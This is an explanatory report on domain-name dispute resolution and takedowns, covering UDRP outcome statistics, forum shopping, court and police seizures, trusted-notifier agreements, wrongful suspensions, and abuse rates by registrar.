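Caseloads have grown in 2026. CircleID's *UDRP Domain Disputes Surge on Back of Mega-Cases* (2026) reported nearly 15% more decisions in the first quarter than a year earlier. The number of disputed names rose by 41%, largely because L'Oréal filed a single complaint about 705 names and the financial company Empower filed another about 537. GigaLaw (2026) reported that decisions rose by more than 11% in the second quarter and that WIPO accounted for about 56.5% of the total.

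Many registrants offer no defence. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse* (2002) that 54% of cases decided before mid-February 2002 were undefended and that complainants won 94% of them. Adjibi and colleagues later analysed 90,153 English-language decisions issued between December 1999 and August 2024. In cases decided by a single panelist, complainants won more than 95% of the time at most providers when the case was undefended. When the registrant took part, the rate was lower but still above 70% at every provider except the small Canadian one, where it was 63%. Complainants won fewer than half of the contested cases that went to three panelists.

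Complainants' high success rate is consistent with fair panels, because the fee discourages weak complaints and many registrants who lose really are cybersquatters. Adjibi and colleagues identified 446 registrants with at least ten disputes each, and 279 of them had lost every one.

### Complaints brought in bad faith

Some trademark owners use the procedure to try to take a name they have no right to. ICANN's term for this is reverse domain name hijacking, and its rules require a panel that finds it to say so in the decision.

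Such findings are rare. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025) reported that panels made them in 27 decisions in the second quarter of 2025, or 1.3% of the total, and in 26 the following quarter. Adjibi and colleagues counted 596 in their dataset. In 290 of these, the complainant had acquired its trademark long after the registrant registered the name, and 169 followed a failed attempt to buy the name. The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name owners, describes a case with both features. The registrant had held the name for 14 years before the complainant had a trademark, and the panel concluded that the complainant must have known it could not win.

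The low number probably understates the problem. Panelists have no guidelines on when a finding is appropriate, and Adjibi and colleagues report that they often avoid making one. Registrants also have little reason to spend money arguing for a finding, because the complainant pays no fine and does not have to cover the registrant's costs. Other owners may give up their names after a threatening letter, before anyone files a complaint.

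In the dispute over ks.com, the panel found that the complaint was full of "material omissions and outright lies" and that the complainant had apparently fabricated a document. The complainant received no penalty, though it lost its fee and some of its reputation.

### Do providers compete to please complainants?

Providers earn money from each case, and complainants decide where to file, so a provider that often rules for registrants may lose business. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a complainant picks the provider most likely to rule in its favor.

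Geist tested the charge by reviewing all 3,094 UDRP decisions issued up to 7 July 2001. Providers choose the panelist when a case has only one, but have less influence over who sits on panels of three, so Geist compared the two. Complainants won 83% of cases before one panelist and 60% before three, Geist reported in a summary of the study, *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001).

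Geist also looked at which panelists received the cases. Six panelists decided 512 of NAF's 966 single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of those 512. WIPO had assigned none of its 1,629 single-panelist cases to either of two panelists seen as sympathetic to registrants.

Critics replied that Geist had counted defended and undefended cases together. A registrant who ignores a complaint does not ask for three panelists, so single panelists hear most undefended cases, which complainants are almost certain to win. That could produce a large gap in success rates between single panelists and panels of three without any bias.

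Geist repeated the analysis in 2002 with 4,332 decisions and separated defended cases from undefended ones. In defended cases, complainants still won 68% of the time before one panelist and 46% before three. They won about 70% of defended cases at WIPO and NAF, but only 50% at eResolution, a Montreal provider that had closed in December 2001. Geist argued that eResolution could not compete with rivals that favoured complainants.

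This answered the point about undefended cases, but the gap between panels has another innocent explanation. A complainant may pay for three panelists when the case looks close, and a registrant may do so when they have a good defence. Adjibi and colleagues found that their data fit this pattern. Three-person panels also decide only about 5.5% of WIPO's cases, according to GigaLaw's *8 Facts About 3-Member Panels in UDRP Cases* (2016). The results from these panels are weak evidence of how the same panelists would decide an ordinary complaint.

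For years, NAF gave a few panelists a large share of its cases, which is harder to explain away. Geist (2010) reported in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* that the lawyer Zak Muscovitch had found that one panelist handled nearly 10% of almost 10,000 cases. In 2012, Muscovitch found that seven panelists had heard nearly half of NAF's cases since March 2010, according to Domain Name Wire. A provider might favour a few panelists because they are quick and reliable, but a registrant facing a single panelist still has to trust the choice made by a provider that the complainant selected.

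Researchers have disagreed about forum shopping ever since. Donahey and colleagues rejected the charge early on, but later studies found that complainants filed more often with the providers that favoured them. More recent comparisons of success rates and market shares have been inconclusive.

Adjibi and colleagues instead studied the law firms that file complaints, because a firm with many cases can learn which provider suits it. They modelled the choices of 291 firms that regularly alternated between providers. For 169 of them, the estimated chance of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past success there. Another 62 firms had permanently switched providers straight after a loss. Together, these firms had filed 26,977 complaints, about 30% of all those in the study.

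That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it includes every complaint by a suspect alternating firm, even if the firm had another reason for choosing the provider for a given complaint. The average correlation was modest, at 0.35, and the model already used past success as one of its inputs. The study also does not show that panelists changed their decisions to attract business. Providers' success rates are now so close that a complainant has little to gain by choosing carefully.

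The same researchers looked for conflicts of interest and found few. Among the busiest panelists, they identified nine disputes in which the panelist's law firm later represented the complainant, an average of three years after the decision. The evidence for bias in individual decisions is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a badly designed incentive.

The incentive would be fairly easy to remove. Adjibi and colleagues suggest that ICANN could assign complaints to providers at random, or revive an old proposal to let registrars choose. They also see a case for using three panelists every time, which they estimate would add only a week. At WIPO's current prices, it would add $2,500 to the price of an ordinary complaint.

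### A review that keeps slipping

ICANN has been reviewing its trademark protections in two phases. The working group for the first phase held its last meeting in October 2020. The second phase covers the UDRP. WIPO still called this phase "long-anticipated" in an account of 2025 published in January 2026.

WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association published a review of the UDRP in December 2025, hoping to guide ICANN's own review. Their project team unanimously supported an internal appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Domain Name News November/December 2025* (2025). The team considered the vast majority of decisions sound, and it warned that parties could abuse appeals and that many procedural details remained open. The report is somewhat persuasive because trademark owners and domain investors usually disagree, though WIPO was assessing a system it designed and in which it is the largest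 provider.

Smaller changes are moving ahead separately. A 2026 ICANN draft of the rules adds arbitration for disputes brought by intergovernmental organisations. These organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so going to court, the usual route for a registrant who loses, does not work well against them.

### Who may hold a restricted name

Some top-level domains are open only to certain people or organisations. A name under .nyc, for example, must belong to someone connected with New York City. Disputes over these names are about whether the registrant met the eligibility conditions when registering and still meets them, not about trademarks.

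The domain .pro, for professionals such as lawyers, doctors and accountants, had an early version of such a procedure. Under ICANN's *Enforcement of Registration Restrictions*, "any interested third party" could challenge a registrant's qualifications. If the challenge succeeded, the registrant could lose the name, and the challenger could take it over if qualified. The registry trained the organisations that heard the challenges but took no part in individual disputes. Both sides could still go to court.

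Trademark owners could also reserve names under .pro, and WIPO checked disputed reservations with a much simpler test. The holder had to produce a trademark certificate and lost the reservation if the details did not match the registration. WIPO did not have to give reasons, and the registry could bring challenges itself. The burden of proof was on the holder, whereas under the UDRP the complainant has to prove everything. Putting the burden on the holder is reasonable when the holder can settle the matter with one document, but less so when a rule is vague.

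The Forum now offers registries a standard eligibility procedure that they can adapt. Its *Registry-Specific (Custom) Policies* lists versions for .bank, .insurance, .music and .vote, among others, with complaints under these four allowed at any time while the restrictions remain in force. A separate policy for .xxx covers names that "did or does not meet the registration requirements", so a registrant who qualified at the start can still lose the name later.

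ICANN does not sponsor the Forum's standard procedure. Registries hire the Forum directly, so complainants cannot choose whichever provider suits them, but the Forum has a reason to keep registries happy. A registry for AI agents would probably need eligibility checks like these more than trademark rules, because it would have to establish who operates an agent and whether that operator still meets the registry's conditions.

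### What makes the UDRP workable

The UDRP can be quick and cheap partly because panels answer a narrow question. They compare a domain name with a trademark and ask why the registrant has the name. They leave more complicated disputes to the courts, but the boundary is not always clear. In a 2025 case brought by a social media influencer, a WIPO panel held that questions of trademark infringement do not automatically put a dispute outside the UDRP. Otherwise, registrants could escape the procedure by complicating the dispute.

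A panelist can also usually work from documents such as trademark certificates, registration dates, emails and screenshots, without questioning anyone. This is less reliable when the registrant does not respond, because nobody challenges a false document like the one in the ks.com case. Another WIPO panel warned in 2025 that pleadings written with AI need careful checking and do not inspire confidence without supporting evidence.

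A decision for the complainant is practical to enforce because the registrar controls the record of who holds the name and can change it even if the registrant is anonymous, lives abroad or never answers. If panels awarded compensation, complainants would have to find the registrant and collect the money, which a registrar cannot do for them.

A registrant who thinks the panel got it wrong can ask a court to decide the dispute afresh, and keeps the name while the case is pending if they sue before the deadline. Many people can't afford to sue, however. Adjibi and colleagues found that legal fees of around $100,000 are common when these disputes go to American federal courts.

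## Takedowns at the request of courts, police and private bodies

Courts, police forces and trade associations are not parties to the contracts between ICANN, registries, registrars and registrants, but they can still get a domain name switched off. They go through a company that controls the name's settings, usually its registry or registrar. A court can order the company to act. Police without a court order and private bodies such as film industry groups need the company's cooperation, which some companies have agreed in advance to give.

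### Court orders and where the registry is based

American authorities can seize a domain name under the same forfeiture laws they use to take houses, cars and boats tied to crime, as Gizmodo has explained. Investigators apply to a judge for a warrant, which contains instructions for a company such as a registrar. The registrant usually finds out when the site disappears. A 2025 warrant from the US Department of Justice required the Phoenix-based registrar Namecheap to redirect four names and all their traffic to substitute servers at a time the FBI would choose.

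Because the order binds the company, the registrant's location matters little. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, is American, as are the registries for .org and .biz, so an American judge can take control of any name under these domains, even if the registrant and the registrar are both abroad. Domain Incite's *Police .uk domain takedowns dive in 2023* reports that Verisign's .com contract with registrars also reserves its right to cancel, redirect or transfer names to comply with a legal order from any government or competent court. When ICANN proposed the same wording for .net, one critic feared that any government could then take a name. The clause permits Verisign to obey such orders but does not oblige it to, so a foreign government without power over Verisign would still need the company to comply voluntarily.

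Some American warrants name foreign companies. The US Department of Justice's *Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024) gave instructions to the German registrar 1API about 911.re and 911.gg, which use the country codes of Réunion and Guernsey. No American registry controls those domains, so investigators had to go to a company they could less easily compel. Operators of AI agents who relied on a model run by a company in one country would be in a similar position to .com registrants, because courts there could order the company to cut them off wherever they lived.

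### The seizure of Dajaz1

In late 2010, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security, seized the domain name of the hip-hop blog Dajaz1 over alleged copyright infringement. Record labels had themselves been giving the blog music to leak for publicity, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Behind US Government’s Failed Domain Name Seizure*.

After a seizure, the government had a deadline for filing a forfeiture complaint, which would have let the blog's owner contest the case in court. Prosecutors instead used sealed filings to get extensions from a judge. Softpedia's *Mistakenly Seized Hip-Hop Blog Returned to Owner After One Year* recounted that the blog's lawyer, Andrew Bridges, asked for proof that a court had granted the extensions and did not receive it.

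The records later showed that even the extensions had gaps. The second ran out on 13 September 2011, and the judge did not sign the next until 19 September, according to Techdirt's *Judge Lets Feds Censor Blog For Over A Year* (2012). The last expired on 11 November, but the government kept the name for about another month. It returned the name in December, more than a year after the seizure, because it lacked probable cause for a forfeiture complaint, and it never brought charges.

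The court papers stayed sealed for another five months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pressed for their release with the First Amendment Coalition and *Wired* magazine, and the government agreed rather than defend the secrecy in court. The papers showed that investigators had spent much of the year waiting for evidence from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group. The RIAA, which had accused the blog, therefore had a large say in how long it stayed offline.

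A judge was involved throughout but heard only from the government. Nobody was there to dispute the labels' account or point out that an extension had lapsed. Because Dajaz1 had no chance to respond, court approval gave it very little protection.

Other owners waited longer. Techdirt's *After Illegally Censoring Websites For Five Years On Bogus Copyright Charges* (2015) reported that the government returned two more seized names in 2015, after five years. ICE had defended its seizures by saying that nobody had challenged them, although the owners of five names had. Techdirt is a fierce critic of these seizures, but its account of Dajaz1 relies on dates in the government's own filings.

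### Police requests to Nominet

In the United Kingdom, police can usually get a .uk name suspended without going to a judge. Under Nominet's *Criminal Practices Policy* (2026), a listed agency certifies in writing that someone is using a name for criminal activity. Nominet then makes administrative checks and gives the registrant at least 48 hours' notice. It can skip the notice given significant evidence of imminent harm to the public, but says such cases are extremely rare and need senior management's approval.

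The list has fifteen agencies, including the National Crime Agency, the Financial Conduct Authority and, since July 2026, the Gambling Commission. The tax authority, HMRC, is due to join them, according to *The Tax Man to get domain takedown powers* (Murphy, 2026).

Nominet does not decide whether a crime took place. It says it lacks the expertise, and points out that the agencies can prosecute the offences they investigate and are publicly accountable. It trains the agencies in what a suspension does, so they can judge whether it is proportionate. A registrant who disputes the accusation must therefore complain to the agency that made it, and can then go to an ombudsman, the police complaints body or a court, depending on the agency. Nominet hears complaints only about how it applied its own policy.

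A .uk name stays suspended, or redirects to an information page, for at least 24 months. Nominet then cancels it, and anyone may register it. Nominet stops this process if the agency confirms that the criminal activity has ended.

Nominet's *Tackling Online Criminal Activity* (2025) records 913 suspensions under this policy in the year to October 2024. Nominet suspended 6,315 names that year after investigating reports from outside data providers about phishing, malware and other scams, so police requests account for a small share of its suspensions. Nominet's *Tackling Online Criminal Activity* (2024) also gives refusals and reversals for the previous year, which can be compared with the older totals Domain Incite collected.

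| Year to October | Names suspended | Requests that led to no suspension | Suspensions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16,632 | 32 | 15 |
| 2018 | 32,813 | 114 | 16 |
| 2019 | 28,937 | 16 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,193 | 3 | 19 |

Almost all the suspensions in 2018, the peak year, came from a City of London Police unit that deals with counterfeiting and piracy. The unit was still the largest source in 2023, with 717 suspensions.

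Nominet's examples of requests that do not lead to a suspension are names that are already suspended, names that a court has transferred, and sites that the registrant has since changed to comply with the law. In none of these does Nominet disagree with the police about whether there was a crime, so the low number of refusals does not mean that it examined the evidence and found it sound.

Reversals are just as hard to interpret. In 2023 they came to about 1.6% of suspensions, a much higher share than in the other years shown, but Nominet lifts a suspension only when the offending behaviour has stopped and the agency agrees. Most of the 13 reversals in 2016 involved sellers of "legal highs" who had been slow to respond to a change in the law. A registrant who never broke the law has no offending behaviour to stop, so this test suits them badly. Domain Incite also complained in 2017 that Nominet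 published neither the names it had suspended nor the number of registrants who had asked for a reversal and failed.

Nominet's registrants get advance notice, which ICANN's contracts do not require for abuse suspensions. But the notice is of limited use to someone who disputes the facts, because the body that made the accusation is also the one that can change the decision.

### A registrar that refused

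Police requests work only if the company agrees to act on them. The Canadian registrar easyDNS refused one from the City of London Police because it came without a court order. Iptegrity's *London police domain seizures under scrutiny after arbitration decision* reports that customers of an Indian registrar, Public Domain Registry, then asked to move their domain names to easyDNS after police had targeted those names too. Public Domain Registry had accepted the police request and would not release them.

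easyDNS complained first to Verisign, the .com registry, which declined to decide. It then used ICANN's procedure for disputes between registrars over transfers, which the National Arbitration Forum administered. The panelist, Bruce Meyerson, ordered the transfer of all three names in January 2014. CircleID's *Domains Locked in London Police Takedown Ordered to Be Transferred* (2014), which is easyDNS's own account, quotes the central finding: no court had prohibited the transfer, so nothing in ICANN's Transfer Policy allowed the registrar to refuse it. In a passage quoted by Revision Legal, a law firm, Meyerson reasoned that the policy presumably asks for a court order because a court's involvement provides some due process.

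The case is a rare instance of ICANN's rules protecting registrants from the police. Murphy (2014), in *Cops can't block domain transfers without court order, NAF rules*, noted that registrars who complied with police requests to block transfers might now be in breach of their ICANN contracts. But the decision concerned transfers, so a registrar could still suspend a name at the police's request as long as it let the customer leave. The customer could then ask a less compliant registrar to reactivate the name. The ruling therefore protected registrants who knew about the transfer rules and could find a registrar willing to fight on their behalf.

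### British court orders for companies abroad

easyDNS's position is common. The UK government says that most registries and registrars are outside the country and want a court order before they will act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets British investigators apply for one. Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act* explains that the orders can cover registries and registrars anywhere in the world. A judge must have reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

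- Someone is using the name, or will use it, for serious crime.
- The crime has a link to the UK, such as a British offender or victim, or it involves unlicensed gambling.
- Blocking access is necessary and proportionate.
- Access will not be blocked without an order, or blocking it informally would seriously harm efforts against the crime.

An order lasts up to twelve months, and a judge can extend it. The government still wants investigators to try a voluntary request first. The powers needed secondary legislation, which the Home Office expected to have in place by the end of November 2026.

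*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) sets out how judges will handle applications. Hearings are private unless the judge decides otherwise. The company and anyone else affected normally get at least two business days to respond, but the judge can go ahead without them if hearing them would defeat the purpose of the application. Investigators must declare that they have disclosed everything material. They must normally serve a request for an extension on the people it affects, and those people can see an application to vary or discharge the order.

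These rules would have helped Dajaz1, whose lawyer could not confirm that extensions existed, but they do not rule out a similar case. The judge may dispense with service, investigators may ask to show some information only to the court, and anyone notified of an application needs permission to tell others about it. According to Nominet, a registry could therefore be unable to alert the registrar, which is often the company that knows the customer.

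It is also unclear how far foreign companies will comply. Disobeying an order is contempt of court, but that is little threat to a registrar with no staff or property in Britain. Companies that insist on a court order may require one from a court in their own country.

### Hollywood as a trusted notifier

A registry can also agree to give weight to reports from a private organisation, known as a trusted notifier. In February 2016, Donuts, which then ran almost 200 top-level domains including .movie and .theater, made such an agreement with the Motion Picture Association of America, the trade body for the big film studios. According to the announcement by MPAA (2016), the agreement covered only large-scale piracy. The association had to send clear evidence of pervasive infringement and state that it had first approached the registrar and the web host.

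Dean Marks, who had negotiated the agreement, gave the US Senate further details in December 2020 in *Questions for Dean Marks from Senator Tillis*. Each referral had to include sample pages or screenshots, identify the law broken and explain how the site broke it. The association also had to confirm that a person had carefully reviewed the site, so it could not just forward the results of an automated scan. Donuts then investigated independently and could consult the registrar and the registrant before deciding whether to suspend the name.

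Under the agreement, the association's referrals had a "presumption of credibility" (TorrentFreak, 2022). Donuts kept the final decision, but a registrant who disagreed started at a disadvantage.

Donuts received only twelve referrals in the first year, according to OnlineDomain (2017). Registrars suspended or deleted seven of the names, Donuts suspended three and a hosting company dealt with one. Donuts consulted the registrar and the registrant about the remaining name, and took no action after questions arose about how closely the site's operators were connected with the infringing content. This suggests that hearing the registrant can change the result even when the notifier is an expert.

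Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, and the Domain Name Association, an industry group, had been considering a dispute procedure for copyright complaints that would have made agreements like the one with Donuts unnecessary. *Donuts took down 11 domains for Hollywood last year* (Murphy, 2017) reports that both organisations had dropped the idea by the end of February 2017. This left copyright complaints without a counterpart to the UDRP, and so without a neutral panel to hear the registrant's side.

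Few registries followed Donuts. In 2020, Marks could name only one other generic-domain registry, Radix, with such an agreement over online piracy. Verisign, GoDaddy Registry and Public Interest Registry had all declined despite repeated approaches. Even where agreements exist, notifiers may rarely use them. The RIAA has the same status at Identity Digital, Donuts's successor, but TorrentFreak's *RIAA’s Pirate Domain Name Policing Efforts Are Unspectacular* found no recent activity in the company's transparency reports in early 2023.

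The film studios also used their agreement after its first year. TorrentFreak linked it to action in 2022 against two streaming sites, Watchsomuch.org and Watchseries.ninja, whose registrars were both affiliates of Donuts. The agreement could therefore affect a .org domain even though the .org registry had refused to join. Notifiers are much more active in .uk, where Nominet has an arrangement with the police that Murphy regards as essentially the same kind of program.

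### Is this private regulation?

EFF objected to the Donuts agreement the day after its announcement because a website could lose its name without a court judgment, and with it everything published on the site, including pages that infringed nobody's copyright. EFF accepted that Donuts had not promised to suspend every name the studios reported, but suspected that Donuts had business reasons to please them, since the studios might buy expensive names under .movie. EFF also expected the studios to present the agreement as a new norm and press other registries to adopt it. Governments might then ask registries to do the same for blasphemy or criticism of officials.

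Supporters of the agreement called it voluntary. *A Response to Paul Vixie's "Notice, Takedown, Borders, and Scale"* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2017) replied that it was voluntary for Donuts but not for the registrants it was aimed at. Donuts could answer that registrants had accepted its anti-abuse policy, which already allowed it to suspend names for illegal activity. That policy gives Donuts a contractual basis for acting, but registrants had no say in which outside body's complaints Donuts would trust.

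The case for notifiers rests largely on speed and expertise. Marks argued that suing pirate sites in federal court is slow and expensive, particularly because their operators are often abroad, and that the film industry has decades of experience in identifying such sites. A registry that knows little about copyright can save time by relying on a detailed report. C-IP2's *Trusted Notifier Program Defended Against Misleading Rhetoric* (2017), from an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, cited Donuts's own view that the first year had been a success for registrants as well as copyright owners. Donuts also said that all eleven sites affected had clearly violated the law.

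These arguments are reasonable for the most blatant pirate sites, and a dozen referrals a year is too few to be mass censorship. They are weaker when it comes to appeals. Donuts may choose to give the registrant a hearing before the suspension, but the announcement described no independent review afterwards, although a registrant who disagrees can still go to court. Donuts was also judging its own decisions when it reported that every suspension was justified.

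EFF was partly right to predict pressure. Marks told senators that companies sometimes join voluntary schemes to avoid regulation, and suggested that the government write to Verisign, GoDaddy Registry and Public Interest Registry urging them to join. Most registries had still not joined by then, so the agreement had not become the industry norm.

Marks also wanted hosting companies, cloud services, payment processors and search engines to adopt the same model. Many AI agents depend on hosts and cloud services. If those companies gave trusted notifiers a presumption of credibility, an agent's operator could lose several services over one accusation and have to persuade each company separately.

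## Errors in domain enforcement: wrongful suspensions and abuse left standing

Anyone with the power to suspend domain names can make two kinds of mistake. Over-enforcement means acting against innocent people or acting too harshly, as the US government did when it kept the blog Dajaz1 offline for a year. Under-enforcement means leaving real abuse in place. Researchers have measured under-enforcement in some detail, while most evidence of over-enforcement comes from cases that made the news.

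### Three sites that went dark by mistake

In February 2011, American authorities investigating child abuse images seized the domain mooo.com. It belonged to a service that let people create free subdomains, such as name.mooo.com, for their own sites. The seizure took down about 84,000 unrelated subdomains. For about two days, visitors to those sites saw a government notice about child pornography.

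The same mistake is still possible. Krebs on Security's *Why Phishers Love New TLDs Like .shop, .top and .xyz* (2024) reports that more phishers are using subdomain providers such as blogspot.com and weebly.com instead of registering their own domain names. Only the provider can disable a single customer's page, while blocking the parent domain affects all of the provider's customers.

The games marketplace itch.io went offline between 8 and 9 December 2024. Acting for the toy company Funko, BrandShield, which uses AI software to look for misuse of brands, had reported one of the site's pages as phishing. Know Your Meme's *2024 Itch.io Takedown* says the report went to both the site's host and its registrar, iwantmyname. In a statement quoted by Game World Observer, itch.io said it had removed the page as soon as it got the notice. The registrar disabled the domain anyway, and for several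 hours only people who knew the site's numerical address could reach it.

Funko and BrandShield blamed the registrar, iwantmyname, while itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, blamed BrandShield, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*. BrandShield and iwantmyname probably both contributed. Funko said that BrandShield had asked only for the removal of one page, but Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* points out that the report alleged fraud and phishing, neither of which seemed to apply. A registrar that believes a phishing report has a reason to suspend the domain. But anyone at iwantmyname who had opened the site would have seen a working marketplace and found that the disputed page was already gone.

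The video-calling company Zoom lost zoom.us on 16 April 2025, although nobody had accused it of anything. Zoom (2025) and GoDaddy Registry both said that the registry had blocked the name by mistake after a communication error with Zoom's registrar, Markmonitor. Murphy (2025) noted in *Zoom says GoDaddy took it down for hours* that Zoom's own name servers were working, but browsers showed an error meaning that the name did not exist.

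The block lasted an hour and 47 minutes. More than 60,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to it-daily's *The cause was not the company itself*. George Mason University's *Zoom Website and Meetings Offline* (2025) records a complete loss of access, and the university did not mark the incident as over until the next morning. Requiring a second confirmation before blocking such a heavily used name might have prevented the outage. A stricter standard of evidence would not have, because no one was weighing evidence.

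### Why wrongful suspensions go uncounted

ICANN's enforcement figures would not include any of these cases. American authorities seized mooo.com, and itch.io and zoom.us are under country-code domains, which ICANN's abuse rules do not cover. For generic domains, ICANN classes a registrar's suspension of a reported phishing name as appropriate action. Since registrars do not have to offer an appeal, the only record of a mistaken suspension may be the registrar's own correspondence.

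One registrar, NiceNIC (2026), reports that in April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 names, paused 8,160 of those names and later restored 350 of the paused ones (4.29%). This percentage is not an error rate, because some of the restored names may have had a real problem that the customer fixed, and some innocent customers may have given up and registered another name. NiceNIC is also unusual among registrars because a very large share of the names it sells end up on blocklists.

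In May 2025, the NetBeacon Institute, which the .org registry created to work on DNS abuse, proposed five subjects for new ICANN policy. One was a way for registrants to challenge mistaken enforcement. Governments have taken up the other four, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee for its June 2026 meeting. The briefing describes the proposal for registrant challenges but does not list it among the governments' priorities.

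### How much abuse remains

The largest recent study of malicious registrations comes from Interisle, an American consulting firm. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, checked the 84,961,989 names created under generic top-level domains in 2025 against the blocklists that email providers, browsers and networks use to protect their users. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of the names, or 10%, had appeared on a blocklist. The researchers judged that criminals had registered about 98% of these themselves and that the rest were hacked sites.

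The researchers also estimate that the true share may be close to 20%. They expect the number of listed names to reach about 10.1 million by the end of 2026, because some criminals leave names unused for months to make them seem more trustworthy. They then add two names for every three on a list, a ratio taken from ICANN research on names registered in batches, which brings the total to 16.8 million. This second step is much less certain, because some of the added names may be harmless and others may already be counted among those expected to be listed later.

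Registrars and registries had suspended few of the listed names in the domains that Rose and Aaron examined closely. By September 2025, 16.3% of the listed .pink names and 9% of the listed .gift names had stopped working. Under .loan, 7.2% had stopped working before their first anniversary. Rose and Aaron also found about 41,000 unlisted names in these three domains that seemed to belong to the same criminals, and all of them still worked. These rates may not be typical, because they chose .loan and .pink for their suspicious growth.

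Many of the names belonged to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online criminals. The American government sanctioned the company in May 2025, and the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 names on FUNNULL's systems. Only 56.6% of those names ever appeared on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron monitored. After the sanctions, FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets at American registrars.

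Registrars do not have to suspend every blocklisted name. Blocklists include investment scams, for example, many of which fall outside ICANN's definition of DNS abuse.

Estimates also depend heavily on how researchers confirm abuse. eco's *topDNS Report* (2026) started with 73,130 web addresses suspected of phishing in May 2026. The strictest method, which compares screenshots with phishing pages staff had already identified, confirmed 1,990 (2.7%). A machine-learning model classified 40,746 as phishing, and 30,561 of those also failed a separate check by an AI model that examines images. The screenshot method can miss new designs, so the unconfirmed reports were not necessarily false, but a registrar that suspended all 73,130 would be relying on very uneven evidence.

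### How fast registrars act

Malicious domains last four to six hours on average, according to research cited by the DNS Research Federation. The federation found that registries and registrars dealt with 11% of reported names within 24 hours in September 2024 and 21% in March 2025. These figures are based on an average of 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day, according to its longer report.

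*INFERMAL*, a study funded by ICANN (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), included only phishing names that someone took down within a month. These stayed up for an average of 61 minutes after appearing on a blocklist. The researchers reported another 768 names to registrars themselves, and those lasted 70 minutes, so the reports made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that registrars may already have been following the same blocklists. The study seems to show much faster action than DNSRF found, but its averages leave out names that stayed up for more than a month, which DNSRF counted as failures.

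NetBeacon measures how quickly individual registrars act on reported names. *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (Bunton, 2026) describes two systems that check these names at growing intervals and then every 12 hours. One runs for 30 days and also looks for changes to the website. The other runs for seven days and counts only action against the domain itself, such as a hold or deletion. Counting late action and website changes adds about 30% to the measured rate.

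It is hard to tell who deserves the credit. An error page could mean that the host closed the account, or only that it blocks visitors from the researchers' country. In June 2026, NetBeacon was planning to publish mitigation rates and median times in a full table with fewer names withheld. That would help the public compare registrars, but fast registrars would look good whether or not they had suspended the right domains.

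### Abuse by registrar

Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names created in 2025. Rose and Aaron's figures for those five, and for NiceNIC, are as follows.

| Registrar | Names created in 2025 | Blocklisted by 30 April 2026 | Share of its new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| NameCheap | 10,204,514 | 816,805 | 8.0% |
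| NameSilo | 3,028,042 | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| NiceNIC | 180,404 | 157,970 | 87.6% |

The concentration is partly due to size, because the top five also sold about 39% of all new names. GoDaddy is on the list mainly because it is the largest registrar. By contrast, Dynadot, Gname and NameSilo together sold about 12% of new names but nearly a third of the blocklisted ones.

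Eight registrars had more than half of their new names blocklisted. NiceNIC had the highest rate but accounted for only 1.9% of all blocklisted names, so ICANN could close it and barely change the total. Closing Dynadot would disrupt millions of names that are not on any list. Requiring large registrars to check new customers more carefully would probably do more good than closing either one.

### What attracts criminals to a registrar

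Nosyk and colleagues studied 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They collected 73 features of the registrars and top-level domains, including prices, payment methods and identity checks. They used a regression model to estimate how the number of phishing names varied with each feature, with the others held constant.

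| Feature | Associated change in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Each $1 of discount | +49% |
| Each $1 off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Software access for opening accounts or registering names (API) | +401% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Checking an email address or phone number before purchase | −70% |
| Slower takedown | Almost none |

An API lets a customer's software deal directly with the registrar's software, so a criminal can buy hundreds of names without filling in a form for each. An increase of 401% means about five times as many phishing names. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the link between APIs and phishing is a correlation and does not show that APIs alone cause the abuse. The researchers knew which services a registrar offered, but often could not tell whether a particular criminal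 had used them.

Cheap names and APIs also attract honest customers, so the researchers built a second model to compare the phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones. In this model, each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by only 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. The basic price and the payment methods made no reliable difference. The large effects in the table are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular customer is a criminal.

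The effectiveness of identity checks also depends on how well registries carry them out. ICANN contrasts Denmark's .dk registry, which checks identities and reports little abuse, with China's .cn domain, which also requires checks but remains among the most abused.

The weak effect of takedown speed suggests that criminals treat replacing lost names as a routine expense. Fast suspension still protects people who would have visited the site later. A registry for AI agents would face a similar problem if operators could replace a revoked credential within minutes for a dollar.

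### What governments want, and the industry's reply

The governments' briefing of June 2026 calls for binding rules on API access for high-volume registrations before ICANN's next round of new top-level domains. Work on this has to wait for progress on the policy for checking a customer's other names. The governments also want:

- monitoring that can detect abuse early, before a short campaign is over
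- more accurate contact details, including a review of the 15 days registrars have to verify them
- more public reporting of what registries and registrars do about abuse
- a policy on abusive subdomains
- central coordination against botnets that generate domain names by formula

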